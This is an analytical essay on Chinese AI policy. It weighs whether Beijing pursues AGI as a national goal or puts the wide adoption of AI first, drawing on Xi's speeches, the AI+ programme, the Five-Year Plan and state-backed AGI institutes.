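The Politburo's session on 28 November 2025 was about governing online content. According to the translators' introduction to CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), Xi appears to see AI more as an aid to the Party's control of the internet than as a threat to it. A month later, Xi praised the country's advances in AI and chips in his New Year address for 2026 (Fortune, 2025). That address is for the whole population and is an occasion for celebrating achievements.

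In a speech to ministers and provincial leaders at the Central Party School in Beijing on 20 January 2026, Xi reportedly called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and compared it to the industrial revolution and the early internet. This is the strongest phrase attributed to him in this period, and it comes from Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI 'epoch-making' as China's focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. The phrase isn't in the milder text of the speech that the Party published in *Qiushi* on 30 April. That text names AI once, in a passage on changing conditions where the other example is China's ageing and shrinking population. Xi says there that a technological revolution led by AI is producing new ways of working, living and learning at an accelerating pace, and that it brings "potential" dangers. The editors may have cut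 the stronger phrase, or it may have reached the press from another source.

The same speech warns officials developing "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth based on advanced technology, not to rush in all at once or throw away the strengths of older industries. Tom's Hardware presented this as a warning about AI spending, but in the published text it covers new technology generally. Trivium China's *Xi wants top officials focused on manufacturing* (2026) treats that focus on manufacturing as the speech's main message.

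Ten days later the Politburo studied "future industries", with a lecture by Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. For this session, both Xinhua's summary and the full text of Xi's speech are public. In the summary, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, Xi tells officials to "guard against related risks". The full text, in *Qiushi*, lists these risks, starting with 技术失控, technology getting out of control. The summary mentions the main targets for the next five years only in general terms, while the full text lists them as quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied AI and 6G.

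A term's absence from a readout, such as AGI's in April 2025, is therefore weak evidence that Xi never used it. AGI's absence from the full January text is better evidence. It isn't conclusive, because the session was about new industries and AI in general is no longer quite one of those, but Xi was listing frontier technologies and did mention AI in robots.

The January speech also uses racing language. Xi talks of seizing the high ground in technology and industry, and says that in more and more fields China is "running alongside" (并跑) others or even "leading the run" (领跑). He is describing future industries as a group, including hydrogen. He wants officials to pace the work by doing easy things before hard ones and near things before distant ones, and he tells local governments not to copy each other's projects and "burn money". He reserves "extraordinary measures" for technologies that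 foreigners can deny China.

Premier Li Qiang held a separate study session on AI for the State Council on 11 February 2026, which Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang also attended. Li called for large-scale commercial use, better coordination of data, computing power and electricity, and forward-looking strategies for "new technologies and pathways", according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026). Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab, who wrote the 2024 proposal for reaching AGI, gave the briefing. Choosing Zhou was a sign of interest in the newest work, if choosing Zheng in 2025 was a sign of indifference to it. A month later the Five-Year Plan included its sentence on exploring 通用人工智能. Xinhua's report of Li's session does not mention AGI, but the session is a reasonable place to start looking for when the idea reached the top of the government.

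The domestic meetings that followed were mainly about subjects other than AI. On 30 July 2026 the Politburo met on the economy and held a study session on military modernisation. Xi spoke about AI at length that month, but at an international conference in Shanghai (Qi, 2026, *Xi Offers Four Observations on AI Development, Governance*). In October Ding told a group of foreign executives and scholars that AI was a "future-shaping technology" that countries must develop, apply and govern, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026).

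On 7 December 2026 the Politburo set its economic priorities for 2027. The first was to expand domestic demand and protect employment, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting on 2027 economic work, Party conduct* (2026). The report covers technology in a phrase about adapting to and leading "the new round of technological revolution", and neither it nor Xinhua's longer Chinese readout mentions AI. The annual Central Economic Work Conference, which normally follows within days, usually produces a more detailed list, so the omission doesn't mean that AI has dropped off the agenda. Still, if the leadership expected AGI to decide the balance of power within a few years, it would have had a reason to mention AI here.

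### Belief, aim and action in the speeches

Xi clearly believes that AI is changing the economy and is dangerous enough to need emergency plans. Nothing in the published speeches shows that he believes AGI is near or would be decisive. They contain no date for human-level AI and no claim that the first country to build it would gain lasting power over the others. He could hold such views privately, but the officials he addresses would have to carry out any race to AGI, and the published instructions to them contain no hint of one.

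The evidence of an aim is better. Xi wants China to move early, gain an advantage in AI and stop depending on American chips, and has wanted roughly this since 2018. Reaching AGI first would be one way to get an advantage, and Johnson is right that the demand for breakthroughs in basic theory is consistent with that goal. But Xi uses much the same language about industries that have nothing to do with AGI. The ChinaTalk contributor, who takes the Party's ambitions in AI seriously, concluded that in April 2025 Xi "definitively did not signal any particular emphasis on AGI", and that the stress on applications ruled out any single technological goal.

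Speeches show only what leaders ordered, and some of these orders suit more than one purpose. The same contributor observes that central planning of computing power would be expected in a push for general intelligence, though a government that wanted AI in every factory would need it too. Xi's warning to local governments about burning money could mean that the leadership isn't racing, or that it plans to concentrate its resources on one project and wants the provinces to stop spending on their own. The second reading would fit his instruction, in the same passage, to treat the whole country as a single chessboard.

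## The AI+ programme and the case that applications come first

Speeches on AI leave the details to officials, and most of those details are in the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), published on 26 August 2025. It is usually called the AI+ Opinions, although "opinions" (意见) in Chinese government are instructions to lower levels of government. All its numerical targets are about using AI, so people who think Beijing puts applications first rely on it heavily. They less often mention that it also requires work on the models.

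### What the AI+ Opinions order

The State Council wants AI used in six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It wants officials to promote AI in crop breeding, legal services, care for the elderly, the carbon market and the supervision of public tenders, and it wants schools to have virtual teachers.

The AI+ programme aims for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Its 2035 goal, which has no number, is for China to have "fully entered" a new stage of intelligent economy and smart society. The Party had already set 2035 as its deadline for basically achieving socialist modernisation.

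The State Council does not say whether the percentages are shares of people, households or companies. The devices it lists include smart cars, phones, home appliances and wearables, so ordinary phone upgrades might account for much of any increase.

In CSET's translation, China will "take the lead" by 2027 in integrating AI with the six fields. The Chinese word, 率先, can mean being ahead of other countries, but here it may only mean that these six fields go first and other fields follow. Even if it does mean competing with other countries, the competition is over adopting AI.

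The State Council put the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, in charge of coordination, which suggests the council sees AI+ mainly as economic policy. Ministries then wrote versions for their own sectors, such as the NDRC's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025) and the education plan in CSET's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026). The industry ministry (MIIT) led the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which eight agencies signed. The agencies want three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing by 2027, along with 1,000 companies for others to imitate.

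The AI+ Opinions contain no scheme for scoring officials. They call for "effective execution and tangible results" and for each region to adapt the work to local conditions. Local governments have set their own numerical targets. Chongqing's city government promised in December 2025 to pass 70% by 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and 80% by 2027. Its five-year AI plan, *重庆市"十五五"人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), lists indicators, each with a 2025 baseline and a 2030 goal.

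It is unclear how heavily a Chongqing official would be penalised for missing a target, but officials do respond to numerical targets like these. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum on the Five-Year Plan, describes local governments racing to build data centres to hit digital targets, often with little regard for power supply or demand. AI+ could similarly lead officials to report high adoption of tools that few people need.

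### Results by late 2026

In November 2026 the NDRC announced that AI's overall penetration rate in key industries had passed 80%, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). This figure covers industries, and it may well count a steelworks that uses AI for a single inspection task. China's 2027 target covers devices and agents, so the figure doesn't show that China beat the target a year early.

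There is good reason to suspect that much of the 80% is shallow. In China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026), Yang Chao, of the State Council's research centre, says manufacturers struggle to use AI at scale because of strict requirements for data and reliability, the variety of production lines, and cost. Yang doesn't see the limitations of large models as the main obstacle. An adviser with this view has little reason to tell the government that wider use of AI in factories depends on AGI.

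The *People's Daily* reported on 8 December that 20 industries had set up more than 1,000 AI applications, and that over 700 million people in China, more than half the population, use generative AI. Its examples include a lithium mine in the Kunlun Mountains with more than 50 driverless trucks, and a fishmonger in Shenzhen who used AI to design a salmon platter shaped like a birthday cake. The NDRC counts more than 10,000 advanced smart factories. Xinhua's *Economic Information Daily* reported that robots did nearly a quarter of the picking in a Tianjin warehouse during the November sales.

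These figures show where companies and people use AI but not how much it adds to output. They are better evidence of the government's priorities. After 2017 the government announced an AI "megaproject" but spent little on it. For AI+, ministries wrote sector plans within months, more than 30 national pilot bases opened for companies to test applications, and officials keep publishing adoption figures. The *People's Daily* reported that in July 2026 the Politburo included AI+ in its instructions for the economy in the second half of the year.

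### AI in the Five-Year Plan

AI+ also has a prominent place in the Five-Year Plan. In a piece for the DigiChina forum, Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. Paul Triolo describes AI in the plan as the "organizing logic" of a broad industrial transformation. The plan calls for national collections of training data, cheaper computing for small companies, and data centres close to clean power. It also calls for very large computing clusters, multimodal models and agents. AGI appears only in the clause about exploring paths towards it.

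Most of the numbers in the central documents are about AI use or the size of the industry. China Briefing's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* lists the plan's main indicators, and the table below compares some of them with goals from the AI+ documents.

| Goal | Number | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration of smart devices and AI agents | over 70%, then over 90% | 2027, then 2030 |
| Model companies for AI in manufacturing | 1,000 | 2027 |
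| Core digital industries as a share of GDP | 12.5% (10.5% in 2024) | 2030 |
| Growth in national R&D spending | over 7% a year | 2026–2030 |
| Better basic theory and model architectures | none | none |
| Very large computing clusters | none | none |
| Paths towards 通用人工智能 | none | none |

The lack of numerical targets for theory and AGI doesn't prove much, because adoption is easier to quantify than scientific discovery. The lack of one for clusters is stronger evidence, because planners could easily have set a target in chips or computing speed, and a government in a hurry to train the best model would have wanted one.

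Part of the plan addresses a long-standing problem in China. Ben Murphy of CSET points out in the forum that universities and state institutes make a much larger share of research breakthroughs in China than in the United States, and that their discoveries often fail to reach companies that could sell them. The plan therefore gives companies more say in national research. This would help companies that chose to pursue AGI, but the drafters are worried about China's weakness in turning research into products.

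Chorzempa also warns against exaggerating the contrast with America. The Chinese plan and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, favour open-source models and call for faster development and adoption. Many writers compare Beijing's documents with the essays of Silicon Valley chief executives instead, which makes the contrast look sharper.

### The applications-first argument

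Three well-known versions of the argument come from Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, and from Kyle Chan. They emphasise different things but are compatible.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that Beijing wants AI adoption to help the economy move away from low-cost exports. The economy also has to grow with fewer workers. China Briefing's table gives GDP growth of 5% in 2025 and labour productivity growth of 6.1%, which implies that the number of workers fell by about 1% (1.05 ÷ 1.061 ≈ 0.99). The plan's target for productivity growth, "above GDP growth rate", implies that the decline will continue. The AI+ Opinions therefore direct AI agents towards jobs with labour shortages, and the NDRC is starting with mining, work at heights and disaster rescue, Yicai reported.

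Party theory also encourages officials to think of AI as a means of production. In Marxism, a society's productive forces are its workers together with the tools and materials they use, and advances in them eventually change how people organise work and property. The State Council uses this vocabulary when it says AI should drive "revolutionary leaps for productive forces". Yang Jianlei, a computer scientist at Beihang University, writes in *Hongqi Wengao*, a journal from the publisher of *Qiushi*, that AI is a new "production tool" (生产工具) and not "digital life" or a second kind of mind. Yang also tells China to avoid "large-model worship". This is one scholar's essay in a Party outlet, though its language is close to the State Council's.

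But officials could call AI a tool and still want AGI. A machine that could do nearly all human work would increase productive forces more than any earlier technology, and a Marxist planner might want it very much. The theory helps explain why officials talk about AI in terms of factories and output, but it gives them no reason to stop short of AGI.

The AI+ Opinions and the Five-Year Plan list the same three Chinese strengths: plentiful data, a complete industrial system and many places to apply AI. Yang adds abundant electricity, and lists advanced training chips among the weaknesses. On this argument, China has good reason to compete on applying AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that Chinese models such as DeepSeek's V3 reached the Western frontier in 2024. That would have been a natural moment to start a crash programme, but the government responded by pushing adoption harder.

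So the plans reward the use of AI. Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, concludes that China's race is about "embedding AI throughout its economy as quickly as possible". Rinehart cites Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University, who asked at a Washington event why the American lead hasn't been more destabilising. Krejsa thought that if Xi believed what American labs say about AI, even a slim American lead should seem nearly intolerable to him. Rinehart answers that Beijing is worried about something else.

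The need for growth and for fewer workers explains why Beijing wants AI in wide use, but AGI would serve those needs better than anything now on sale. The case for "applications first" therefore also depends on the leaders thinking that AGI is distant, or that getting it first matters little. In *Does China care about AGI?*, Chan (2026) says there is still much doubt in China about whether current methods lead to AGI, and that people there expect to catch up quickly if America gets there first. Chan also thinks policymakers see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, and says that nobody "won" the internet. AI+ resembles the Internet+ programme of 2015.

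The evidence for these premises is thinner than the evidence about needs and strengths. Much of it consists of omissions from official documents or the opinions of scientists and executives. One piece of Chan's evidence supports the opposite view. Chan quotes a 2023 *People's Daily* article to show that the Politburo meant "general AI" as opposed to specialised AI. But the passage also calls general AI "strong AI" and says it can generalise in a human-like way, which is close to what Americans mean by AGI. All three versions of the argument predate the Five-Year Plan, though Chan's testimony to Congress does not.

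### Ding's theory of diffusion

A government that puts applications first may still be competing for power. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have gained more from spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, than from inventing them. These technologies keep improving, have uses in many industries and lead to further inventions.

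Ding thinks general-purpose technologies take decades to raise productivity, with gains that come from many industries at once. In this view, a large pool of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local uses matters most. Ding is arguing against an older account, in which a country rises by dominating a new industry early and collecting the profits. That account leads governments to care most about who is first.

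The historical cases are the core of the book. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in the chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding argues that this was because the United States spread machine tools and standardised production more widely and trained more mechanical engineers. In the late twentieth century Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, Ding argues, because computers spread faster through the rest of the American economy.

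On this theory, Beijing could believe that AI will decide the balance of power, see itself in a contest with America and act urgently, all without trying to reach AGI first. Phrases such as "win the strategic initiative", which Chorzempa quotes from the Five-Year Plan, would fit a race to adopt AI just as well, so they are weak evidence of an AGI race unless something else in the text points to AGI.

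The theory fits China imperfectly. Ding has argued elsewhere that China is much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them. Schaefer cites a Chinese state think tank's estimate that about 28% of Chinese organisations' computing is in the cloud, against roughly 60% in the United States. AI+ may therefore be partly an attempt to repair a weakness, despite what the official documents say about China's advantages.

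AGI also might not spread the way electricity did. Ding's technologies spread slowly because people had to learn to use them and rebuild their factories around them. An AI that could do the engineers' work might spread much faster, and its first owner might gain a great deal before anyone else caught up. Someone who expects such an AI soon will not find the machine-tool example very reassuring. The theory shows that putting diffusion first makes sense for a government that sees AI as a normal, if very important, technology, but it can't show whether China's leaders see AI that way.

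### Frontier research inside AI+

The main objection is that AI+ isn't only about applications. In the AI+ Opinions, the State Council orders stronger research on basic theory, new model architectures, more efficient training and better performance on complex tasks. It calls for breakthroughs in AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which are most useful for training very large models. It also encourages researchers to explore AI's "uncharted territories", which revives the bolder language of Xi's 2018 speech.

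Officials also see application as a way to advance research. The NDRC says practical use should "pull" technological innovation over the next five years (以落地应用牵引技术创新), CCTV reported in November 2026. Yang describes how this might work: factories produce difficult engineering problems, solving them improves chips and models, and the improvements go back to the factories. Yang wants China to move from following to leading. Applications can also fund research, because companies with hundreds of millions of users can spend some of their revenue on training the next model. Matthew Johnson goes further and treats diffusion and frontier work as a single strategy.

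The people involved in AI+ and AGI also overlap. The People's Daily website chose Zhu Song-Chun, the director of the Beijing institute for AGI, to host a programme about AI+. People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026) mentions his post without suggesting that it is at odds with the subject.

This refutes the strong version of the applications-first argument, that Beijing is content to use whatever models come along. Beijing wants its own models, and wants them to be very good. The objection is weaker against the claim about priorities. The AI+ Opinions put the orders on models and chips under "basic support capabilities", as means to the six fields of application, and set no targets or dates for them. The call to explore several technical paths suits a government that doesn't know which one will work. It fits less well with a sprint, in which a government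 would normally put most of its money into the likeliest path.

Wide use also competes with frontier research for advanced chips, which China is short of. Chips that are serving 700 million users aren't available to train the next model. Revenue from users also takes years to build up, too long to help anyone who expects AGI in 2027. A government that believed AGI was close would eventually have to tell officials to favour training over use. The State Council instead tells them to share computing power widely, asking for it to be "accessible to all, easy to use, cost-effective".

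## State-backed AGI programmes and the case that AGI is a national goal

Chinese officials who promote AI in factories and schools also fund research explicitly labelled AGI. The recipients range from a Beijing institute developing a simulated child to a contest in Anhui with a tourism category. Some analysts think this work shows that AGI is already a national goal. Matthew Johnson argues that AGI research and the spread of AI belong to a single state strategy. William Hannas, a former CIA analyst, and Huey-Meei Chang, both at CSET, argue that China has pursued general AI for years by methods that people who follow only language models miss.

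### The Beijing institute

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is the only Chinese lab that openly makes AGI its sole mission, according to CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*. Zhu Song-Chun, a computer vision researcher, returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, to found it in September 2020. Peking University's *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* (2023) names the city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology as its backers. BIGAI's researchers are trying to build "general intelligent agents" with people's core mental abilities, so "general" in the institute's name clearly means human-like.

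CSET's full study found that Zhu had recruited about 30 top scientists from leading American and British universities and had chosen not to build large language models. Zhu wants AI to learn many tasks from little data. The study's summary gives no budget. According to BIGAI's own brochure, Zhu set up AGI classes for students at Peking and Tsinghua universities in 2021, and in 2023 BIGAI and Peking University opened a national key laboratory for general AI, with Zhu as director.

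The institute's best-known product is Tongtong, a simulated little girl, whom the city government mentioned in its 2024 work report. The science reporter He Liang (March 2026) described version 3.0 in *全球首个通用智能人“通通”3.0版亮相*. It learns in a simulated town and, according to the institute, has the mind of a five- or six-year-old. In February 2026, as Qian notes, the Chinese company MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. BIGAI is a serious attempt at AGI, but China's most useful AI was being developed elsewhere.

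Zhu has told high-level state bodies that the project matters as much as "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. CSET gives this comparison some prominence, but Zhu was promoting his own institute. The comparison is evidence of the status he wanted for it, which the state may not have granted.

### City and provincial plans

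In May 2023 the city of Beijing issued 21 measures to promote artificial general intelligence (AGI, 通用人工智能). Officials promised to pool computing power from several clouds, create open training data, fund research on large-model algorithms and build platforms for testing AGI. They listed uses in medicine, finance and self-driving cars. Jin (2023, *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector*) reported that a companion plan aimed to expand the city's core AI industry to 300 billion yuan ($42 billion) by 2025. The city's AI industry reached 450 billion yuan in 2025, half the national total, according to Zhang (2026, *从追赶到“摸高”，中国大模型的AGI征途*), though the two figures may not cover the same businesses. Companies in Beijing had registered 259 large models by July 2026.

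Anhui, an inland province west of Shanghai, published a three-year plan that October. In Anhui Province's *安徽省通用人工智能创新发展三年行动计划（2023—2025年）* (2023), officials set out to seize the "commanding heights" of general AI and build up the province's industry. They also mention the province's early lead in "cognitive" large models, probably meaning those of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company in the provincial capital. Xinhua's *East China's Anhui to boost artificial intelligence innovations* (2023) gives a target of 14,000 petaflops of computing power by 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.)

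Anhui is unusual in having published its spending. By December 2025 it had paid out 308 million yuan (about $44 million) under two rounds of AI policies, according to *2025全国通用人工智能创新应用大赛圆满收官* (Hong, 2025). The province and the China Computer Federation also run a national contest for general AI applications. More than 1,300 teams have entered since the contest came to Anhui, and over 20 of their projects went into use there in two years.

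In April 2025 Shanghai's economic and information technology commission put out a call for AGI work in five fields: embodied, scientific, spatial, swarm and brain-inspired intelligence. In 2024 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software opened a centre for AGI software. Its researchers study how large models work, look for new ways to write software that runs on many processors at once, and apply AI to scientific computing. Johnson's Jamestown Foundation article documents both initiatives but gives no budgets or results.

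### The Wuhan projects

CSET's most detailed case is Wuhan, a city of heavy industry and universities in central China. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes how two groups from Beijing set up in the same high-tech zone there.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation came to Wuhan in May 2021 and, with Huawei and the zone's administration, announced a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform" to put AI into the city's industry, science and commerce. The main product is Zidong Taichu, a model that handles several kinds of data, with a reported 100 billion parameters. By September 2024 the city's AI computing centre, which runs the model, was reportedly serving 300 companies and had helped develop more than 200 applications.

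Peking University then set up an institute in November 2022, with Zhu as its chief scientist. Its task is to build a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people in which officials could test policies before adopting them. Version 1.0 was ready by October 2024. Zhu said it could help manage megacities, for example by monitoring population flow, and give early warning of problems.

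Hannas and colleagues think these projects are more than smart-city services because the developers believe that an AI that deals with real factories and people, or a close simulation of them, will keep learning until it becomes general. The developers also expect the improved AI to do the work better. If they are right, every new client in Wuhan also helps to train a future AGI.

The computing power behind the Institute of Automation's model is modest for that ambition. The AI computing centre had 400 petaflops in September 2024. If that figure is for 16-bit precision, as is usual for such centres, it is about as much as 400 Nvidia H100 chips can deliver. Leading labs were by then training models on tens of thousands of chips. Hannas and colleagues could fairly reply that the Wuhan developers are trying a method that needs less computing, but the study reports no result showing that the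 method works, such as a system that became more general through its work in the city.

### Two arguments for a national goal

Johnson argues that it is a mistake to ask whether Beijing prefers AGI or applications, because both serve the Party. Wide use of AI brings it growth and legitimacy, and breakthroughs at the frontier give it a capability that foreigners can't cut off. The state builds computing centres, funds research and contests, and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn the results into products. Johnson says local governments tested the idea of AGI from 2020, and the central government then adopted it.

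Hannas and Chang reach a similar conclusion by studying scientists. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) describes a state-backed effort to gain a "first-mover advantage" in AI by modelling human cognition. For CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, their team searched Chinese papers from 2018 to 2022 for work that might lead to AGI. Most covered routine applications, but the team found a significant body of work on what it calls precursor technologies and concluded that China's claims to be pursuing AGI were genuine.

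CSET made the argument again in a reply to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general, who had praised China for concentrating on applications. It agreed that China does this but said that China also sponsors several routes to AGI, including brain-inspired AI, brain-computer interfaces, and robots that learn from the world.

Anyone who measures China's interest in AGI by its language models will miss BIGAI and much of the work in Wuhan. But the study of papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because a similar search would probably find "precursor" research in any country with many AI scientists. Chinese scientists were certainly doing this research, but that doesn't establish that AGI is a national goal.

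Two details in the Wuhan study are better evidence about the state. In January 2025 the National Natural Science Foundation, the country's main funder of basic research, called for "humanlike cognitive learning frameworks" in a guide for AGI projects. In March 2024 a business newspaper reported that Wu Zhaohui, then a vice minister of science, had said China should explore general AI by multiple paths (多路径探索通用人工智能发展). A similar clause on exploring paths to 通用人工智能 went into the Five-Year Plan two years later. Wu was speaking for a central ministry and the foundation distributes central government money, so AGI was a research aim of the central government before 2026.

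Hannas and colleagues go further, listing the national government among those in a race to AGI. They cite DeepSeek's description of itself and CSET's own study of research institutions for this, but neither is a government statement. They also say the science foundation's guide confirms state backing for the Wuhan simulator, but the passage they quote is a general call for trustworthy simulations and doesn't mention Wuhan.

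### Local plans as evidence of what Xi wants

Two local programmes, BIGAI and the first Wuhan project, came two or three years before the Politburo's April 2023 sentence about general AI. No published order from the top leadership called for them, and scientists seem to have persuaded a ministry and two cities to sponsor them. Beijing's measures came within a month of the sentence, and Anhui's plan and a set of measures in Shanghai followed that October.

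Local officials evidently took the sentence as a signal. Because their plans responded to it, they add little to what the sentence reveals about the Politburo. Long lists of programmes tend to count this one signal several times by treating the sentence and every local response as separate pieces of evidence.

The Anhui plan shows that a reference to Xi can mean little. It says it implements Xi's "important instructions", but the instructions it names are about developing "new-generation AI", and provincial plans routinely open with such a tribute. The plan also says it was drafted on the orders of the provincial Party committee and government.

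Johnson finds it telling that Shanghai's call for AGI projects came in the same month as Xi's Politburo session on AI. The call is dated 21 April 2025, four days before the session. Shanghai's officials may have known the session was coming. They could also have planned the call independently, as they had been promoting an AGI "ecosystem" since 2023.

Hannas and colleagues have a better argument for taking local programmes seriously. They point out that Chinese technology policies often start as local demonstrations, and that at least two have started in Wuhan. The city of Beijing's phrase about "new paths" to general AI also later appeared, slightly altered, in the national plan. A local programme can therefore preview national policy, but most pilots presumably go nowhere, and there is no way to tell at launch which ones will be adopted nationally. The study illustrates "China's intent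 to roll out AGI from Wuhan" with a slogan from an institute's website about serving the whole country from Wuhan, but any ambitious institute would say something similar.

Xi's January 2026 warning to local governments about copying projects and wasting money also counts against this argument. He made no exception for provincial AGI plans, as he probably would have if he saw them as central to a race.

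### AGI as a label

Zhu's complaint in Geopolitechs that companies use the word AGI to raise money could apply to provinces too. Anhui's 2025 general AI contest included categories for biomedicine, tourism, manufacturing and the metaverse. The head of the province's science and technology department said at the contest that Anhui aimed to take a leading position in industrial uses of AI and in AI for science. The provincial government's *Anhui Province issues Several Policies for Building a High Ground for Innovation* (2025) offers to refund 20% of the cost of outstanding applications of "general AI", up to a million yuan (about $140,000). A hospital or a car-parts factory could collect that money for using an ordinary language model.

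Shanghai's officials used the term even more loosely. The covering notice to Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023-2025 年）* (2023) gives the purpose as building an innovation ecosystem for 通用人工智能 (AGI) and a world-class industrial cluster. The measures themselves open with nearly the same sentence, but they call the ecosystem "open and safe" and omit the term for AGI. Both versions are about large models, and officials apparently didn't think the change in wording affected what the city was going to do.

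Beijing's own English version of its measures refers to the growth of the "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) sector" (Beijing Municipal Government, 2023). CSET's translation of the *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)* (Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform, 2024) instead uses "General Purpose" AI in the title of the same measures. The city's choice of "AGI" seems to support Johnson, but "sector" doesn't, because companies can't yet be selling a technology that nobody has built.

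Some of these plans do fund frontier research, however. Hangzhou's *杭州市建设人工智能产业发展高地实施方案（2025 年版）* (2025), a draft from DeepSeek's home city, describes AGI as the "core engine" of new productive forces. It sets targets for companies, investment funds and industry models, but it also calls for two foundation models of international standard by the end of 2025 and offers to share the cost of "trial-and-error" and "disruptive" research. The Beijing measures similarly include work on brain-inspired and embodied systems that has no quick commercial use. These provisions suggest interest in something beyond existing products, regardless of what the plans mean by "AGI".

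A lab can also do AGI research without calling it that. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, another state-backed lab, published research on a system that trains its agents on records of their work. The lab claims that the system found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Many American researchers would call this a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, but Qian found that the institute described it in terms of AI+ adoption targets. A count of Chinese programmes with AGI in the title would therefore include a tourism contest but miss this research.

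### Johnson's reading of the AI+ programme

Johnson's case that AGI is a *national* goal depends heavily on the State Council's AI+ Opinions of August 2025. In the Jamestown article, Johnson concludes that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark".

CSET's translation of the AI+ Opinions does not contain the term AGI. The closest the State Council comes is a line supporting "multi-path technology exploration", which recalls Wu Zhaohui's phrase about multiple paths to general AI but does not mention general AI. Johnson's account of the document adds that idea in several places. For example, Johnson says the document urges companies to become "AI-native enterprises" with operating logics "rooted in general intelligence", where the translation has "based on AI".

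The State Council's benchmarks measure how widely people use smart devices and AI agents. They set no minimum for what an agent must be able to do, so China could reach the 90% target with agents that book train tickets, without building any that could do most office and factory jobs. Johnson could argue that agents capable of those jobs would amount to AGI, whatever the State Council calls them. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds that Chinese labs use a similar definition of AGI, "smart enough to do human work".

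The two-pillar argument as a whole is also hard to disprove, because if spreading AI and building AGI are one strategy, every adoption target supports it. Johnson did make some testable predictions, and in October 2025 expected "more prescriptive targets on compute, model capability, and agent deployment" in the short run. Ministries and cities have since set many more deployment targets. But the Five-Year Plan, which came five months later and was the obvious place for compute and capability targets, has no number for computing clusters or model capability.

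Johnson's starting date is also doubtful. Johnson and CSET both trace the national goal to the State Council's 2017 plan. Heide, who read the documents in 2023, found that the 2017 plan and its successors rarely mention general systems, and that building them had only recently become an explicit priority for policymakers.

Johnson is more convincing in arguing that Beijing doesn't have to choose between better models and wider use. A government can want both, as most governments with an AI industry do, without having decided that the models must reach human level or that China must get there first. Qian instead explains the programmes as a movement from below, in which scientists describe their AGI research in whatever terms the state currently rewards. This explanation fits BIGAI's history and the Shanghai institute's choice of words. It is also consistent with AGI slowly gaining support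 among China's leaders, as it seems to have done by March 2026.

### The argument from Chinese models in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the debate shifted from documents to products. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of coding tests, and put it level with models that had been at the American frontier only weeks before. The two releases led a writer in The Wire China to reject the view that China is "not AGI-pilled".

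The writer was right that people had mistakenly judged Moonshot's engineers by government plans for factories and hospitals. But it would also be a mistake to judge the Politburo by Moonshot's K3 model. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's essay in The Wire China, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), had encouraged this confusion. Its full title contrasts China with "U.S. companies", so it compares the Chinese government's strategy with American businesses. K3 is a good reason to doubt that contrast for Chinese companies, but not to doubt the essay's claim that the top leaders had not made AGI a national target.

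Chinese companies also had plenty of their own reasons to build such models. Z.ai's shares rose more than 1,100% up to mid-July, Fortune (2026) reported, and at times the company was worth over a trillion Hong Kong dollars ($128 billion), though its revenue the previous year was $106 million. When K3 came out, the shares fell 40% in two days. A company in that position will try to build leading models whether or not the government asks it to. Even Meituan, which most Chinese people know for food delivery, has trained a large model that competes with American ones.

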